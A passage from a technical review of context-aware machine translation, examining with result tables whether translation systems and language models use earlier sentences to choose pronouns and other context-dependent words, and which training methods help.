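| Word choice that fits the topic | 66 | 33 |
| No visible connection with the context | 292 | 1,211 |

Only 122 of the 1,625 improvements, or 7.5 percent, were visibly connected to the context. The share was 23 percent for Italian, where the texts were talks, and 3 percent for German, where they were news. In one of the German cases, the previous sentence was about police seizing cocaine. The context-aware system correctly translated "raids" as *Razzien*, while the sentence-level system left the word out.

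Kim and colleagues suspected that the extra input was acting as regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely. They tested this by increasing dropout, a standard form of regularization that switches off random parts of the network during training. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Training | Italian, sentence-level | Italian, with context | German, sentence-level | German, with context |
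|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout 0.1 | 31.4 | 32.5 | 28.9 | 30.3 |
| Dropout 0.3 | 33.7 | 33.5 | 32.3 | 32.0 |
| Much more training data | – | – | 40.2 | 39.9 |

With more dropout, the sentence-level systems improved by 2.3 and 3.4 points, and the advantage of context disappeared. The context-aware systems had evidently gained from being harder to overfit rather than from the content of the previous sentence.

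The study is weaker evidence that context has no value. Correcting a pronoun hardly changes a BLEU score, and the previous English sentence doesn't directly give the gender of a German noun. Many of the 1,503 unexplained improvements may also be due to chance, since any two separately trained systems will each do better than the other on some sentences.

Later work on systems with an extra encoder for context found a similar effect. *Does Multi-Encoder Help?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) concluded that the extra encoder also acts as a source of noise, which makes training more robust, especially when there is little training data. *A Case Study on Context Encoding* (2023) questions whether the encoder produces only noise, because its output depends on the context it receives. But the study also found that such systems can do well on ContraPro when the context is random. A system with an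 extra encoder doesn't necessarily learn to use it. In one experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, a system that read the previous German sentence through an extra encoder scored 42.9 percent on ContraPro, compared with 43.0 percent for the sentence-level system.

### Replacing the context

A cleaner comparison keeps the system fixed and changes only the context. Mohammed and Niculae (2024) did this in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* with nine open language models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The models were versions of Llama 2, TowerBase, TowerInstruct, EuroLLM and ALMA, which is another adaptation of Llama 2 for translation. The researchers also trained a small translation model on talks for comparison.

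Each model translated talks from English into German and French. The prompt contained the sentence to translate, either alone or with one of three kinds of context, which were the five preceding sentences with their human translations, five sentence pairs from an unrelated talk, or random tokens from the model's vocabulary. The table gives some of the COMET scores for German, on a scale of 0 to 100.

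| System | No context | Random tokens | Unrelated sentences | True context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM (9 billion) | 85.8 | 85.2 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| TowerInstruct (13 billion) | 85.1 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 76.0 | 56.8 | 81.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 79.0 | 42.6 | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| Small translation model | 75.4 | 67.9 | 75.3 | 75.4 |

The larger Llama 2 model gained 6.8 points from context, but it also gained 5.6 points from unrelated sentences, which contain no clue to the meaning of the sentence it was translating. The unrelated sentences included five examples of English followed by German, which probably helped a model with little training in translation to recognize the task.

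EuroLLM and TowerInstruct, the best translators, scored almost the same in all four conditions. Mohammed and Niculae take this robustness to random tokens as a sign that the models don't use context properly. But ignoring random tokens or unrelated sentences is sensible, and a model that did so while using real context well could get the same scores, because COMET hardly responds to the few words that depend on other sentences.

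### Swapping the antecedent

The test on ContraPro is more precise because it changes only the part of the context that matters. It uses items whose antecedent is one to five sentences before the pronoun and replaces the antecedent with a random word of another gender. If a system takes the gender from the antecedent, its pronoun should change.

Stojanovski and colleagues had also swapped German antecedents, but they used synonyms and changed the expected pronoun to match, so a fall in accuracy counted against the system. Mohammed and Niculae treat a fall in accuracy as evidence that the system relied on the antecedent, which makes sense only if the expected pronoun stays the same. In that case, a system that relied only on the antecedent would get almost every item wrong after the swap. The table gives generative accuracy in percent.

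| System | German, true context | German, antecedent swapped | German, random tokens | French, true context | French, antecedent swapped | French, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM (9 billion) | 29.6 | 21.8 | 24.5 | 36.7 | 25.4 | 0.7 |
| TowerInstruct (13 billion) | 32.2 | 27.8 | 21.8 | 40.4 | 30.3 | 14.1 |
| ALMA (13 billion) | 35.5 | 29.7 | 5.7 | 34.4 | 26.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 31.1 | 25.5 | 3.0 | 35.1 | 25.6 | 2.2 |
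| Small translation model | 56.2 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 65.0 | 57.7 | 51.6 |

Across the nine language models, the swap lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points in German and 7 to 11 in French. The models therefore use the antecedent, but most of their correct answers remained correct when it was replaced. With the true context, they produced the expected pronoun in only 26 to 36 percent of German items and 30 to 40 percent of French items, which limited how far accuracy could fall.

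The small translation model was much more accurate than any of the language models, but in German it lost only 2.7 points when the antecedent had the wrong gender. Without any context, it scored 41.7 percent. Most of the benefit it got from context must therefore have come from something in those sentences other than the antecedent's gender. One possible source is an earlier pronoun, such as the *sie* in the door example, which a system can repeat.

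The swap has its own flaws. The replacement is a random word, so the altered sentence may make no sense. An article left in the old gender would also contradict the new noun, and a system that followed the article would appear to ignore the context. The fall in accuracy doesn't show whether the pronoun changed to the new noun's gender or the translation just got worse. Counting the pronouns that took the new gender would distinguish the two cases.

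On these short subtitles, the random tokens disrupt translation itself, so the test doesn't measure reliance on context. With them, Llama 2 produced the right German pronoun in 3 percent of the items, although always writing *es* would be right in about a third. Its COMET score fell from 43 to 28, so it had mostly stopped producing usable translations. Even TowerInstruct, which seemed robust on the talks, lost 10 points in German and 26 in French.

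The researchers' contrastive scores are harder to trust. Four of the nine models scored between 10 and 14 percent in French with true context, where always choosing the masculine would give about 50 percent. These low scores probably reflect a problem with the scoring, since neither a default nor a failure to use context can explain them.

All nine models date from 2023 and 2024. The swap with generative scoring requires only a model's output, so testers could also run it on the commercial models of 2026. Mohammed and Niculae used only open models because they also wanted to examine the models' internals.

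### The words that translators rely on

To judge whether a network uses the right words, researchers need to know which words those are. In *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?* (2021), Yin, Fernandes and colleagues asked 20 professional translators to identify them. For each item, the translators saw an English sentence and two French translations that differed in one word. They chose the right translation, highlighted the words that had helped them most and said how confident they were. The resulting collection, SCAT, has about 14,000 pronoun items from subtitles. The researchers also collected judgments on ambiguous words.

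| Context the translators saw | Pronouns, right answers | Pronouns, not at all confident | Ambiguous words, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 27.0% | 88.7% |
| Previous English sentence | 90.6% | 13.2% | 88.7% |
| Previous French sentence | 93.0% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| Previous sentence in both languages | 93.6% | 6.7% | 87.1% |
| Five previous sentences in both languages | 95.9% | 2.8% | 88.7% |

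Translators chose pronouns much more accurately when they could see one earlier sentence, and the earlier French sentence helped more than the English one. They got 96 percent of pronouns right when the antecedent was visible and 75 percent when it wasn't. They highlighted the antecedent more often than anything else, and did so about three times as often in the French text as in the English.

Context from other sentences made no difference for ambiguous words, where translators mostly highlighted words in the current sentence. This supports using such words to study how systems weigh context they have already received. The finding may be too strong, though, because the researchers built these items automatically, and some had the wrong preceding sentences.

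The highlighted words are an imprecise standard. Any two translators agreed on the right pronoun 91 percent of the time, but the overlap between the words they highlighted averaged only 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yin and colleagues also point out that choosing between two finished translations differs from translating. Someone who has to write the French may look at the English more.

### Attention compared with the translators' choices

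For each token, a Transformer assigns other tokens weights that add up to 1 and combines information from them in proportion to those weights. Many attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. In a translation model, encoder heads connect words of the source text with each other, decoder heads connect each word of the translation with earlier ones, and cross-attention heads connect the translation with the source.

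Yin and colleagues measured how much attention a Transformer gave the highlighted words when it processed an ambiguous pronoun with five earlier sentences of context in both languages. A head that spread its attention evenly would give these words 4 percent. The best encoder head gave them 61 percent, the best cross-attention head 13 percent, and the best decoder head 10 percent. The system had a head that focused on the right English words but none that focused on the right French ones, which the translators had found more useful.

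High attention to a word doesn't show that the output depends on it, so the researchers also hid parts of the context and measured contrastive accuracy. They compared the ordinary system with a version trained further to attend to highlighted words.

| Hidden part of the context | Ordinary system | System with guided attention |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.5% | 86.7% |
| Highlighted words | 75.1% | 55.0% |
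| A random tenth of the words | 76.0% | 80.4% |
| All English context | 65.5% | 73.0% |
| All French context | 70.6% | 67.6% |
| All context | 65.3% | 68.7% |

The ordinary system lost 7.4 points when the highlighted words were hidden, hardly more than the 6.5 points it lost when random words were hidden. The system with guided attention lost 31.7 points, so it did depend on the words that translators use. It did even worse than it did with no context, perhaps because the remaining words misled it.

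The other rows suggest that the ordinary system used the two languages together. Compared with no context, French context alone raised its accuracy by only 0.2 points and English context alone by 5.3, but both together raised it by 17.2. Some of the losses may have occurred because the system had not seen text with such gaps in training.

### Attribution

Attribution methods estimate how much each input token contributed to a prediction. Mohammed and Niculae used two because such methods often disagree. Input erasure removes parts of the input and measures how the prediction changes. ALTI-Logit traces each token's contribution to the predicted word's score through the network's layers. The researchers then calculated the antecedent's share of the total contribution.

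Mohammed and Niculae applied both methods to five of the language models, on 2,000 ContraPro items with two sentence pairs of context. The antecedent had the lowest share in EuroLLM and TowerInstruct, the two best translators of the five. In TowerInstruct, however, the context as a whole had a higher share than in any other model. They conclude that such models need training that directs them to the relevant parts of the context.

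A low share suggests limited use of the antecedent but doesn't prove it. The antecedent is usually one word among dozens, and it could determine whether the network writes *er* or *sie* while having little effect on whether it writes a pronoun at all. The swap tests the effect on the choice of pronoun more directly, and both experiments indicate that the language models make limited use of the antecedent.

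### Changing what a head attends to

Experiments on attention heads can show whether attention to an antecedent affects the choice of pronoun. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) tested versions of Opus MT and a small NLLB model that they had fine-tuned on text with context. They changed one head at a time, setting its attention weight on the antecedent to 0.01 or 0.99 and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. If accuracy falls at 0.01, the network relies on that head's attention to the antecedent. If accuracy rises at 0.99, the head could have helped more than it did.

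The attention heads with the largest effects connected the German pronoun with the German antecedent. For one decoder head in Opus MT, lowering that attention weight cut accuracy on ContraPro by more than 10 points, and raising it added more than 5. Other heads attended strongly to the antecedent, but changing their weights had no effect. A third group hardly attended to it, but forcing them to do so raised accuracy by up to 3 points. The networks therefore had unused capacity for finding antecedents.

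In 2026, Maka and colleagues extended the method to four language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and two versions of EuroLLM). Testing every head against every pair of words would have taken thousands of runs per model, so they first used the network's gradients, which indicate how a small change in each weight would affect the result, to estimate which heads were worth testing. This cut the computation by more than 96 percent and let them cover 50 combinations of model, target language and kind of ambiguity.

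Some heads improved accuracy in several languages, and a few did so for more than one kind of ambiguity. Many heads with high attention to a clue again had no effect on accuracy. The researchers varied the attention of two such heads in the smaller EuroLLM model from 0.01 to 0.99, and accuracy stayed within the margin of error. They think other heads compensate by performing the same function.

Such redundancy limits what an experiment on a single head can establish. If accuracy falls when a head stops attending to the antecedent, the network was relying on that head, but if accuracy stays the same, the head may be irrelevant or another head may have taken over. Forcing a head to attend to a particular word can also improve accuracy more than training it to do so. Forcing one EuroLLM head to attend to the pronoun in the English sentence added 3.6 points on ContraPro, while training it to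 do so added only 1.0.

Both studies rely on contrastive accuracy, with human translations as the target-side context. They don't show whether the same heads matter when a system has to use its own earlier translations.

### Which words need context

Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Need Context?*, looked for context dependence in human translations rather than system output. They used software that matches each word of a translation to the corresponding words in the source, running it first on the source sentence alone and then with another source sentence in front. If part of the translation then matches the added sentence, the words of the original sentence will have fewer matches.

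The table shows the percentage change in the average number of matches per word when the added sentence was the real previous one and when it was a random one. Function words include pronouns, articles and conjunctions, and content words include nouns and verbs.

| Words and added sentence | German–English | English–German | English–Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, previous sentence | −13.4 | −12.3 | −11.5 |
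| Pronouns, random sentence | −8.5 | −7.4 | −11.5 |
| All function words, previous sentence | −6.7 | −8.4 | −7.1 |
| All function words, random sentence | −4.8 | −5.7 | −6.7 |
| Content words, previous sentence | −4.8 | −5.1 | −6.5 |
| Content words, random sentence | −2.9 | −3.0 | −4.5 |

Appicharla and colleagues conclude that function words, particularly pronouns, depend most on context, while names hardly depend on it. But adding a random sentence as context produces more than half of the effect in every column of results. The system may simply match a pronoun in the translation with any similar pronoun in the added sentence.

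Subtracting the effect of the random sentence leaves 1.9, 2.7 and 0.4 points for function words and 1.9, 2.1 and 2.0 for content words, so the difference between the two groups largely disappears. Pronouns still stand out by about 5 points between German and English, in both directions, but not in Hindi. All the added sentences are in the source language, whereas the translators who built SCAT found the antecedent mostly in the French text.

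## What makes a system learn to use context

Forcing an idle attention head to attend to the antecedent made some networks choose pronouns better, so the obstacle may lie in their training rather than their design. Researchers have offered three explanations for why networks fail to learn to use context: few training sentences need it, most training collections no longer record which sentences came from the same document, and the networks in many experiments may be too small. Each explanation suggests remedies, but some of these have improved only how a system ranks ready-made translations, not the translations it produces.

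### A weak signal

Training raises the probability of human translations word by word, normally weighting every word equally. Suppose, for illustration, that one word in a thousand needs context and, like *sie* in the earlier example, would gain 0.89 nats from it. That averages about 0.0009 nats per word. The network could gain as much by making every word 0.09 percent more probable, so training puts little pressure on it to look at other sentences.

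Some kinds of context-dependent expression are much rarer than that. Maka and colleagues, whose 2025 study also supplied TowerBase's ctxPro scores, applied the ctxPro rules to a standard English–German collection of transcribed talks. They excluded examples with more than one kind of context-dependent expression. Of the rest, 21,977 contained a form of address, 6,915 contained a pronoun whose gender depends on its antecedent, and only 19 contained a verb that English leaves out but German needs. About 123,000 contained none of these.

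### Adding examples that need context

Maka and colleagues tested whether this scarcity matters by varying it. They took Opus MT, which had learned from separate sentence pairs, and trained it further on examples with up to three preceding sentences. They kept the number of examples fixed and replaced those that need no context with examples of gender-dependent pronouns. The table gives contrastive accuracy on ContraPro, averaged over five training runs.

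| Training text | Pronoun examples | Share of all examples | ContraPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | 0 | 0% | 69.2% |
| Talks | 3,000 | 2.4% | 74.7% |
| Talks | 6,915 | 5.6% | 78.5% |
| Talks and subtitles | 0 | 0% | 70.3% |
| Talks and subtitles | 10,915 | 8.1% | 83.6% |
| Talks and subtitles | 18,915 | 14.0% | 85.2% |

The systems' own translations also improved on ctxPro, while COMET scores on ordinary talks barely changed. ContraPro comes from the same subtitle collection as the added subtitles, which may have raised the scores in the last two rows. The rise from 69 to 78 percent came from training on talks alone, so it is more reliable evidence.

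What the system learned is less clear. The ctxPro rules discard most sentences in which *es* refers to nothing, so the added examples probably contain *er* and *sie* more often than ordinary text does. If so, they would weaken the default to *es* as well as teach the system to find antecedents. The 2020 retraining on examples without antecedents raised ContraPro accuracy by ten points, mostly by weakening that default, so a rise of this size doesn't prove that the system uses context better.

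A second experiment tested whether training on one kind of ambiguity helps with another. The researchers trained TowerBase on 50,000 random subtitle examples for each language direction, then replaced some of them with examples of one kind of ambiguity in one direction. The table gives the resulting changes in generative accuracy on ctxPro for English to German, in percentage points.

| Examples added | Gender | Formality | Missing verb |
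|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 63.6 | 46.9 | 29.6 |
| 6,900 for gender | +7.6 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| 10,000 for formality | +0.4 | +5.4 | +0.6 |
| 1,200 for missing verbs | +0.6 | +0.2 | +12.5 |

Each kind of example helped with its own kind of ambiguity but changed accuracy on the others by at most 1.1 points across all combinations of languages and kinds. Each combination had only one training run, so differences that small may be noise.

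There was more transfer between languages. The German examples with missing verbs also raised accuracy on missing verbs in Spanish, French and Russian by 2.5 to 3.3 points, but there was no such effect for forms of address. The researchers had expected closely related languages to help one another most, but this was mostly not the case. TowerBase generalized no better than the much smaller NLLB.

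These results make it risky to judge a system's use of context from pronouns alone. In the Opus MT experiment, adding almost 39,000 examples of forms of address changed the ContraPro pronoun score by less than a point.

TowerBase's general translation quality changed little in the four directions where it received extra pronoun examples, with BLEU changes ranging from −0.8 to +1.2.

### Hiding words of the current sentence

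Fernandes and colleagues tried to make the existing examples more instructive. Their method, context-aware word dropout, is used only during training. It replaces random words in the current source sentence with a placeholder and leaves the context intact, so the network has to rely more on the surrounding sentences to predict the translation.

One of their examples is *The Church is merciful. It always welcomes the misguided lamb.* The German word for "church" is feminine, so *It* should be translated as *Sie*. A sentence-level system and an ordinary context-aware one both began the second sentence with *Es*, but the system trained with word dropout began it with *Sie*.

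The table gives contrastive accuracy on ContraPro for different shares of hidden words. As in the measurements of information gain, some systems were trained only on talks, while larger ones were first trained on web data. The sentence-level system trained only on talks scored 43.0 percent, and the larger sentence-level system scored 46.6 percent.

| Context | First trained on web data | None hidden | 10% hidden | 20% hidden |
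|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous German sentence | no | 57.4 | 58.7 | 60.7 |
| Previous sentence in both languages | no | 61.1 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| Previous German sentence | yes | 76.8 | 76.3 | 77.5 |
| Previous sentence in both languages | yes | 80.3 | 80.4 | 80.0 |

Word dropout raised the small systems' scores by 3 to 5 points but hardly helped the larger ones. It also raised the score from 42.9 to 47.6 percent for a system with an extra encoder for context.

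The researchers' measure of the information gained from context also rose with the share of hidden words. BLEU rose too, but not because of context. In German, training with hidden words raised BLEU by 0.9 points both for the small system with context in both languages and for the sentence-level system, which sees no context. Hiding words is a form of regularization, which helps small networks whether or not they use context.

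Fernandes and colleagues evaluated pronoun translation only by contrastive accuracy. The evidence on free output comes from Maka and colleagues, who compared word dropout with other methods on Opus MT. All systems in the table below were trained on the full collection of talks. The middle three columns give generative accuracy on ctxPro for English to German.

| Method | BLEU | Gender | Formality | Missing verb | ContraPro |
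|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33.9 | 60.5 | 38.6 | 6.8 | 78.9 |
| Word dropout, 30% hidden | 33.9 | 60.3 | 38.7 | 8.6 | 78.4 |
| Extra weight on marked words | 33.7 | 66.2 | 39.8 | 8.1 | 85.1 |
| More training on examples chosen by rules | 33.6 | 68.2 | 39.5 | 6.5 | 84.5 |
| More training on examples chosen by the model | 33.6 | 67.3 | 41.8 | 7.2 | 84.4 |

Word dropout made the system slightly better at supplying missing verbs and changed nothing else. The other methods improved its handling of pronouns, both when it ranked given translations and when it produced its own.

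The method in the third row strengthens the weak signal directly. The ctxPro rules mark the words that need context, and training counts an error on a marked word eleven times. In the invented example above, this would raise those words' share of the signal from 0.1 to about 1 percent.

The last method selects training examples without rules. After ordinary training, the researchers computed how much context raised the probability of each word in the training translations. They ranked the examples by the largest gain for any one word, because one pronoun is enough to make an example depend on context, and trained the network further on the top 30,000. The researchers hoped that training on examples where the network already uses context would teach it to use context in harder ones. This might not work for a kind of ambiguity where the network doesn't yet use context, since those examples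 would show no gain and not be selected.

None of the methods helped much with missing verbs, which is unsurprising because the talks contain few examples and reweighting or reselecting can only use those. TowerBase gained 12.5 points from 1,200 added examples.

The model's own selection also worked best when the researchers applied the methods that need no rules to NLLB in ten language directions. On average, it added 5.8 points on missing verbs, 1.9 on gender and 0.1 on forms of address, and lowered BLEU by 0.5. Word dropout's largest gain was 1.0 point, on missing verbs.

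### Whole documents from back-translated text

All of these methods need training text that is still divided into whole documents. Most large collections of translated text don't keep documents whole, but ordinary web text in a single language usually does, and back-translation turns it into training data. To train an English-to-German system, researchers have an existing system translate documents written in German into English. The new system then learns to produce the original German from the machine-translated English. The errors are mostly in the input, and the system learns to write from text written by people.

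A person writing in German about a door (*Tür*, feminine) calls it *sie* in the next sentence, so training data with German output written by people contains correct links between sentences. But Post and Junczys-Dowmunt suspect that bilingual web documents often contain machine translation. If a sentence-level system wrote the German, many of its pronouns would be defaults, and a network trained on them would learn to ignore earlier sentences.

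Their 2023 English–German data had 205 million back-translated sentences in 7 million documents and 162 million sentences from parallel sources, 117 million of which came with documents. Training drew equally from the back-translated and parallel data. The systems differed only in which of these supplied documents and which supplied single sentences. The documents, or parts of them, were up to 250 tokens long.

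In the generative scores compared earlier, the system that took its documents only from back-translated text was by far the best at German pronouns, getting 70.5 percent right. Adding parallel documents lowered this to 47.8 percent.

The advantage doesn't extend equally to other expressions. For missing verbs in Russian, document training helped greatly, but the source of the documents made little difference. The three systems produced the expected word in 26 to 28 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for a sentence-level system.

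Context helps only a little on ordinary text. The German system trained on back-translated documents had a COMET score of 62.1 with context and 62.2 without on news and other texts from the 2022 WMT contest. The subtitle sentences that directly follow each ContraPro item should contain fewer hard pronouns, and on these the system beat the sentence-level one by 3.3 points, compared with 11.1 on the ContraPro sentences.

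The researchers repeated part of the experiment with public data, using 311 million German news sentences in 14 million documents. The system trained on back-translated documents scored 83.4 percent on contrastive pronoun choices, against 50.8 percent for the sentence-level system. When translating freely, it scored 64.3 percent on pronouns. Both systems scored 35.8 BLEU. Public parallel data has too few document boundaries to compare back-translated documents with parallel ones, so the finding that parallel documents do harm rests on the researchers' private data.

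### A few words in place of a document

Another way to deal with missing documents is to approximate them. In *Improving Word Sense Disambiguation in Neural Machine Translation with Salient Document Context*, Rippeth, Carpuat and colleagues (2023) grouped sentences whose web addresses suggested that they came from the same page. This produced 9.4 million "pseudo-documents", each with 2 to 10 sentences in no particular order. They then extracted the 5 or 10 most salient words from each pseudo-document and put them in front of every sentence in it.

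In one example, *I went to the bank after lunch* follows either *finance money vault checking deposit* or *nature river water forest shore*. The German for *bank* should be *Bank* in the first case and *Ufer* in the second. The context words were chosen with either tf-idf, a standard score that favors words frequent in one document and rare in others, or YAKE!, a keyword extractor that also considers where a word appears.

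In a test of free output on 20,545 English sentences with ambiguous words from MuCoW, the sentence-level system produced a correct German word, and no wrong one, in 60.1 percent of sentences. The best system, which received ten words from YAKE!, did so in 60.6 percent, or about 100 more sentences. A system that instead received a random sentence from the same pseudo-document got 59.8 percent. The differences from the sentence-level system are statistically detectable in a test this large, but tiny.

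The gain is probably small because the clue to an ambiguous word is usually in the same sentence, which would also explain why the keywords helped most with short sentences. Adding keywords slowed training by 26 percent, while adding a whole extra sentence slowed it by 38 percent. When the researchers gave the keywords to the ordinary sentence-level system without training it on them, translation quality fell steeply, and some of the output had no basis in the source.

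### Larger models

Post and Junczys-Dowmunt also varied the size of their English–German document system by changing the number of encoder layers and the width of the feed-forward part, which processes each word separately after attention has combined information from several words. The table shows some of the results. Its last column covers free output when the antecedent is in another sentence.

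| Encoder layers | Feed-forward width | Parameters (millions) | BLEU | Contrastive accuracy | Generative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000 | 146 | 27.0 | 65.2 | 58.4 |
| 12 | 4,000 | 297 | 28.4 | 70.6 | 66.0 |
| 6 | 8,000 | 322 | 27.8 | 71.7 | 62.8 |
| 12 | 16,000 | 750 | 28.9 | 75.8 | 68.5 |
| 18 | 16,000 | 977 | 29.3 | 75.5 | 69.4 |

Larger systems were better at both choosing and producing pronouns. The usual research model has six layers, so earlier experiments may have underestimated what context can do. The systems in the second and third rows are nearly the same size, and the deeper one was 3.2 points better in free output but slightly worse at ranking. Extra layers give the network more rounds of attention, which could help it connect a pronoun with a noun several sentences away, but the experiment didn't test this.

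Small size can't be the main cause of insensitivity to context, though. The language models that Mohammed and Niculae tested had 7 to 13 billion parameters, yet they produced the right German pronoun far less often than a small translation model trained on talks.

### What language models gain from running text and lose in fine-tuning

That result is surprising, because language models should have an advantage. They learn by predicting the next word of running text, so most sentences in their training data come after the context needed to interpret them. A model that has just read *Tür* can predict *sie* better if it uses the noun's gender. Language models can learn this without translated documents. Back-translation gives translation models similar training, though less directly.

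There is some evidence that the practice carries over to translation. *The Fine-Tuning Paradox* (2024) tested how well language models use a document to determine animacy, which in English decides between *it* and *he* or *she*. Falcon-40b, an open model with 40 billion parameters, scored 0.91 before any training on translation pairs.

Fine-tuning then reduced this ability. After Falcon-40b was fine-tuned on 18,000 pairs, it scored 0.85, although its general translation quality had improved. Across the models and amounts of data in the experiment, the correlation between the number of training pairs and accuracy was −0.55. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports the same experiment and adds larger sets of translations collected from the web, where the correlation was −0.49. This is probably because the sentences in such pairs have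 no preceding text, so the model learns to translate without using it.

Fine-tuning damaged only some abilities. Two measures of how literally the models translated idioms stayed stable or improved. The clue to an idiom is often in the same sentence, so training on sentence pairs still gives models practice with such clues.

The models tested by Mohammed and Niculae show no such decline for pronouns. With 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 produced the right German pronoun in 26.1 percent of items with true context, and the three models built on it did slightly better, with 28.9 percent for TowerBase, 30.6 for ALMA and 30.7 for TowerInstruct. But Llama 2 translates the subtitles badly, so the general improvement from fine-tuning could hide a decline in how well the models use context. TowerInstruct's fine-tuning data also contained some examples with context, though Mohammed and Niculae consider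 them insufficient. They recommend fine-tuning that explicitly teaches a model to use the relevant parts of the context.

Several groups have since fine-tuned language models on longer passages. According to the survey by Appicharla and colleagues, Yachao Li and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 could not translate documents of more than 512 tokens after fine-tuning on single sentences. Fine-tuning on a mixture of sentences and passages of about 1,000 tokens gave the best translations into English, and the longer passages also improved accuracy on context-dependent expressions. *Multilingual Contextualization of Large Language Models for Document-Level Machine Translation* (2025) uses a similar mixture of whole documents, sentences with context and single sentences to preserve the model's quality on isolated sentences.

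Longer training passages aren't always better. *DocHPLT* (2025) fine-tuned language models on single sentences, on blocks of 2, 5 and 10 sentences, and on whole documents. Blocks of ten gave the best translation quality in almost every case, and whole documents did consistently worse. For Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), shorter blocks or single sentences were sometimes best, as in translation from English into Malayalam and Urdu. The scores measure general quality, so they are weak evidence of how well the models handle pronouns or ellipsis.

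A developer can also add a language model to a translation system without changing the system itself. According to the survey by Appicharla and colleagues, Petrick and colleagues (2023) combined the word probabilities of a sentence-level system with those of a language model trained only on documents in the target language, and corrected for what the translation system had already learned about that language. This generally improved the translations, even with a language model of 35 million parameters, and a 13-billion-parameter Llama model did better still. The survey also reports that Koneru and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 to correct whole documents that another system had translated one sentence at a time. This improved both the general scores and those for context-dependent expressions, and it worked better when the model was given human translations of the earlier sentences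 than when it was given its own.

Better scores after such training could still come from something other than the context, as they did in the dropout experiments of 2019. *Speech Translation Refinement using Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning a model to improve speech translations with the help of context, then shuffling the sentences within each document. Quality fell noticeably, and it fell further when the researchers mixed in sentences from other documents. By contrast, TowerInstruct's COMET score had hardly changed when Mohammed and Niculae replaced its context with unrelated sentences, so fine-tuning with context may have made the fine-tuned model depend more on what is in its context. The test measured general quality in free output, and it doesn't show which words changed.
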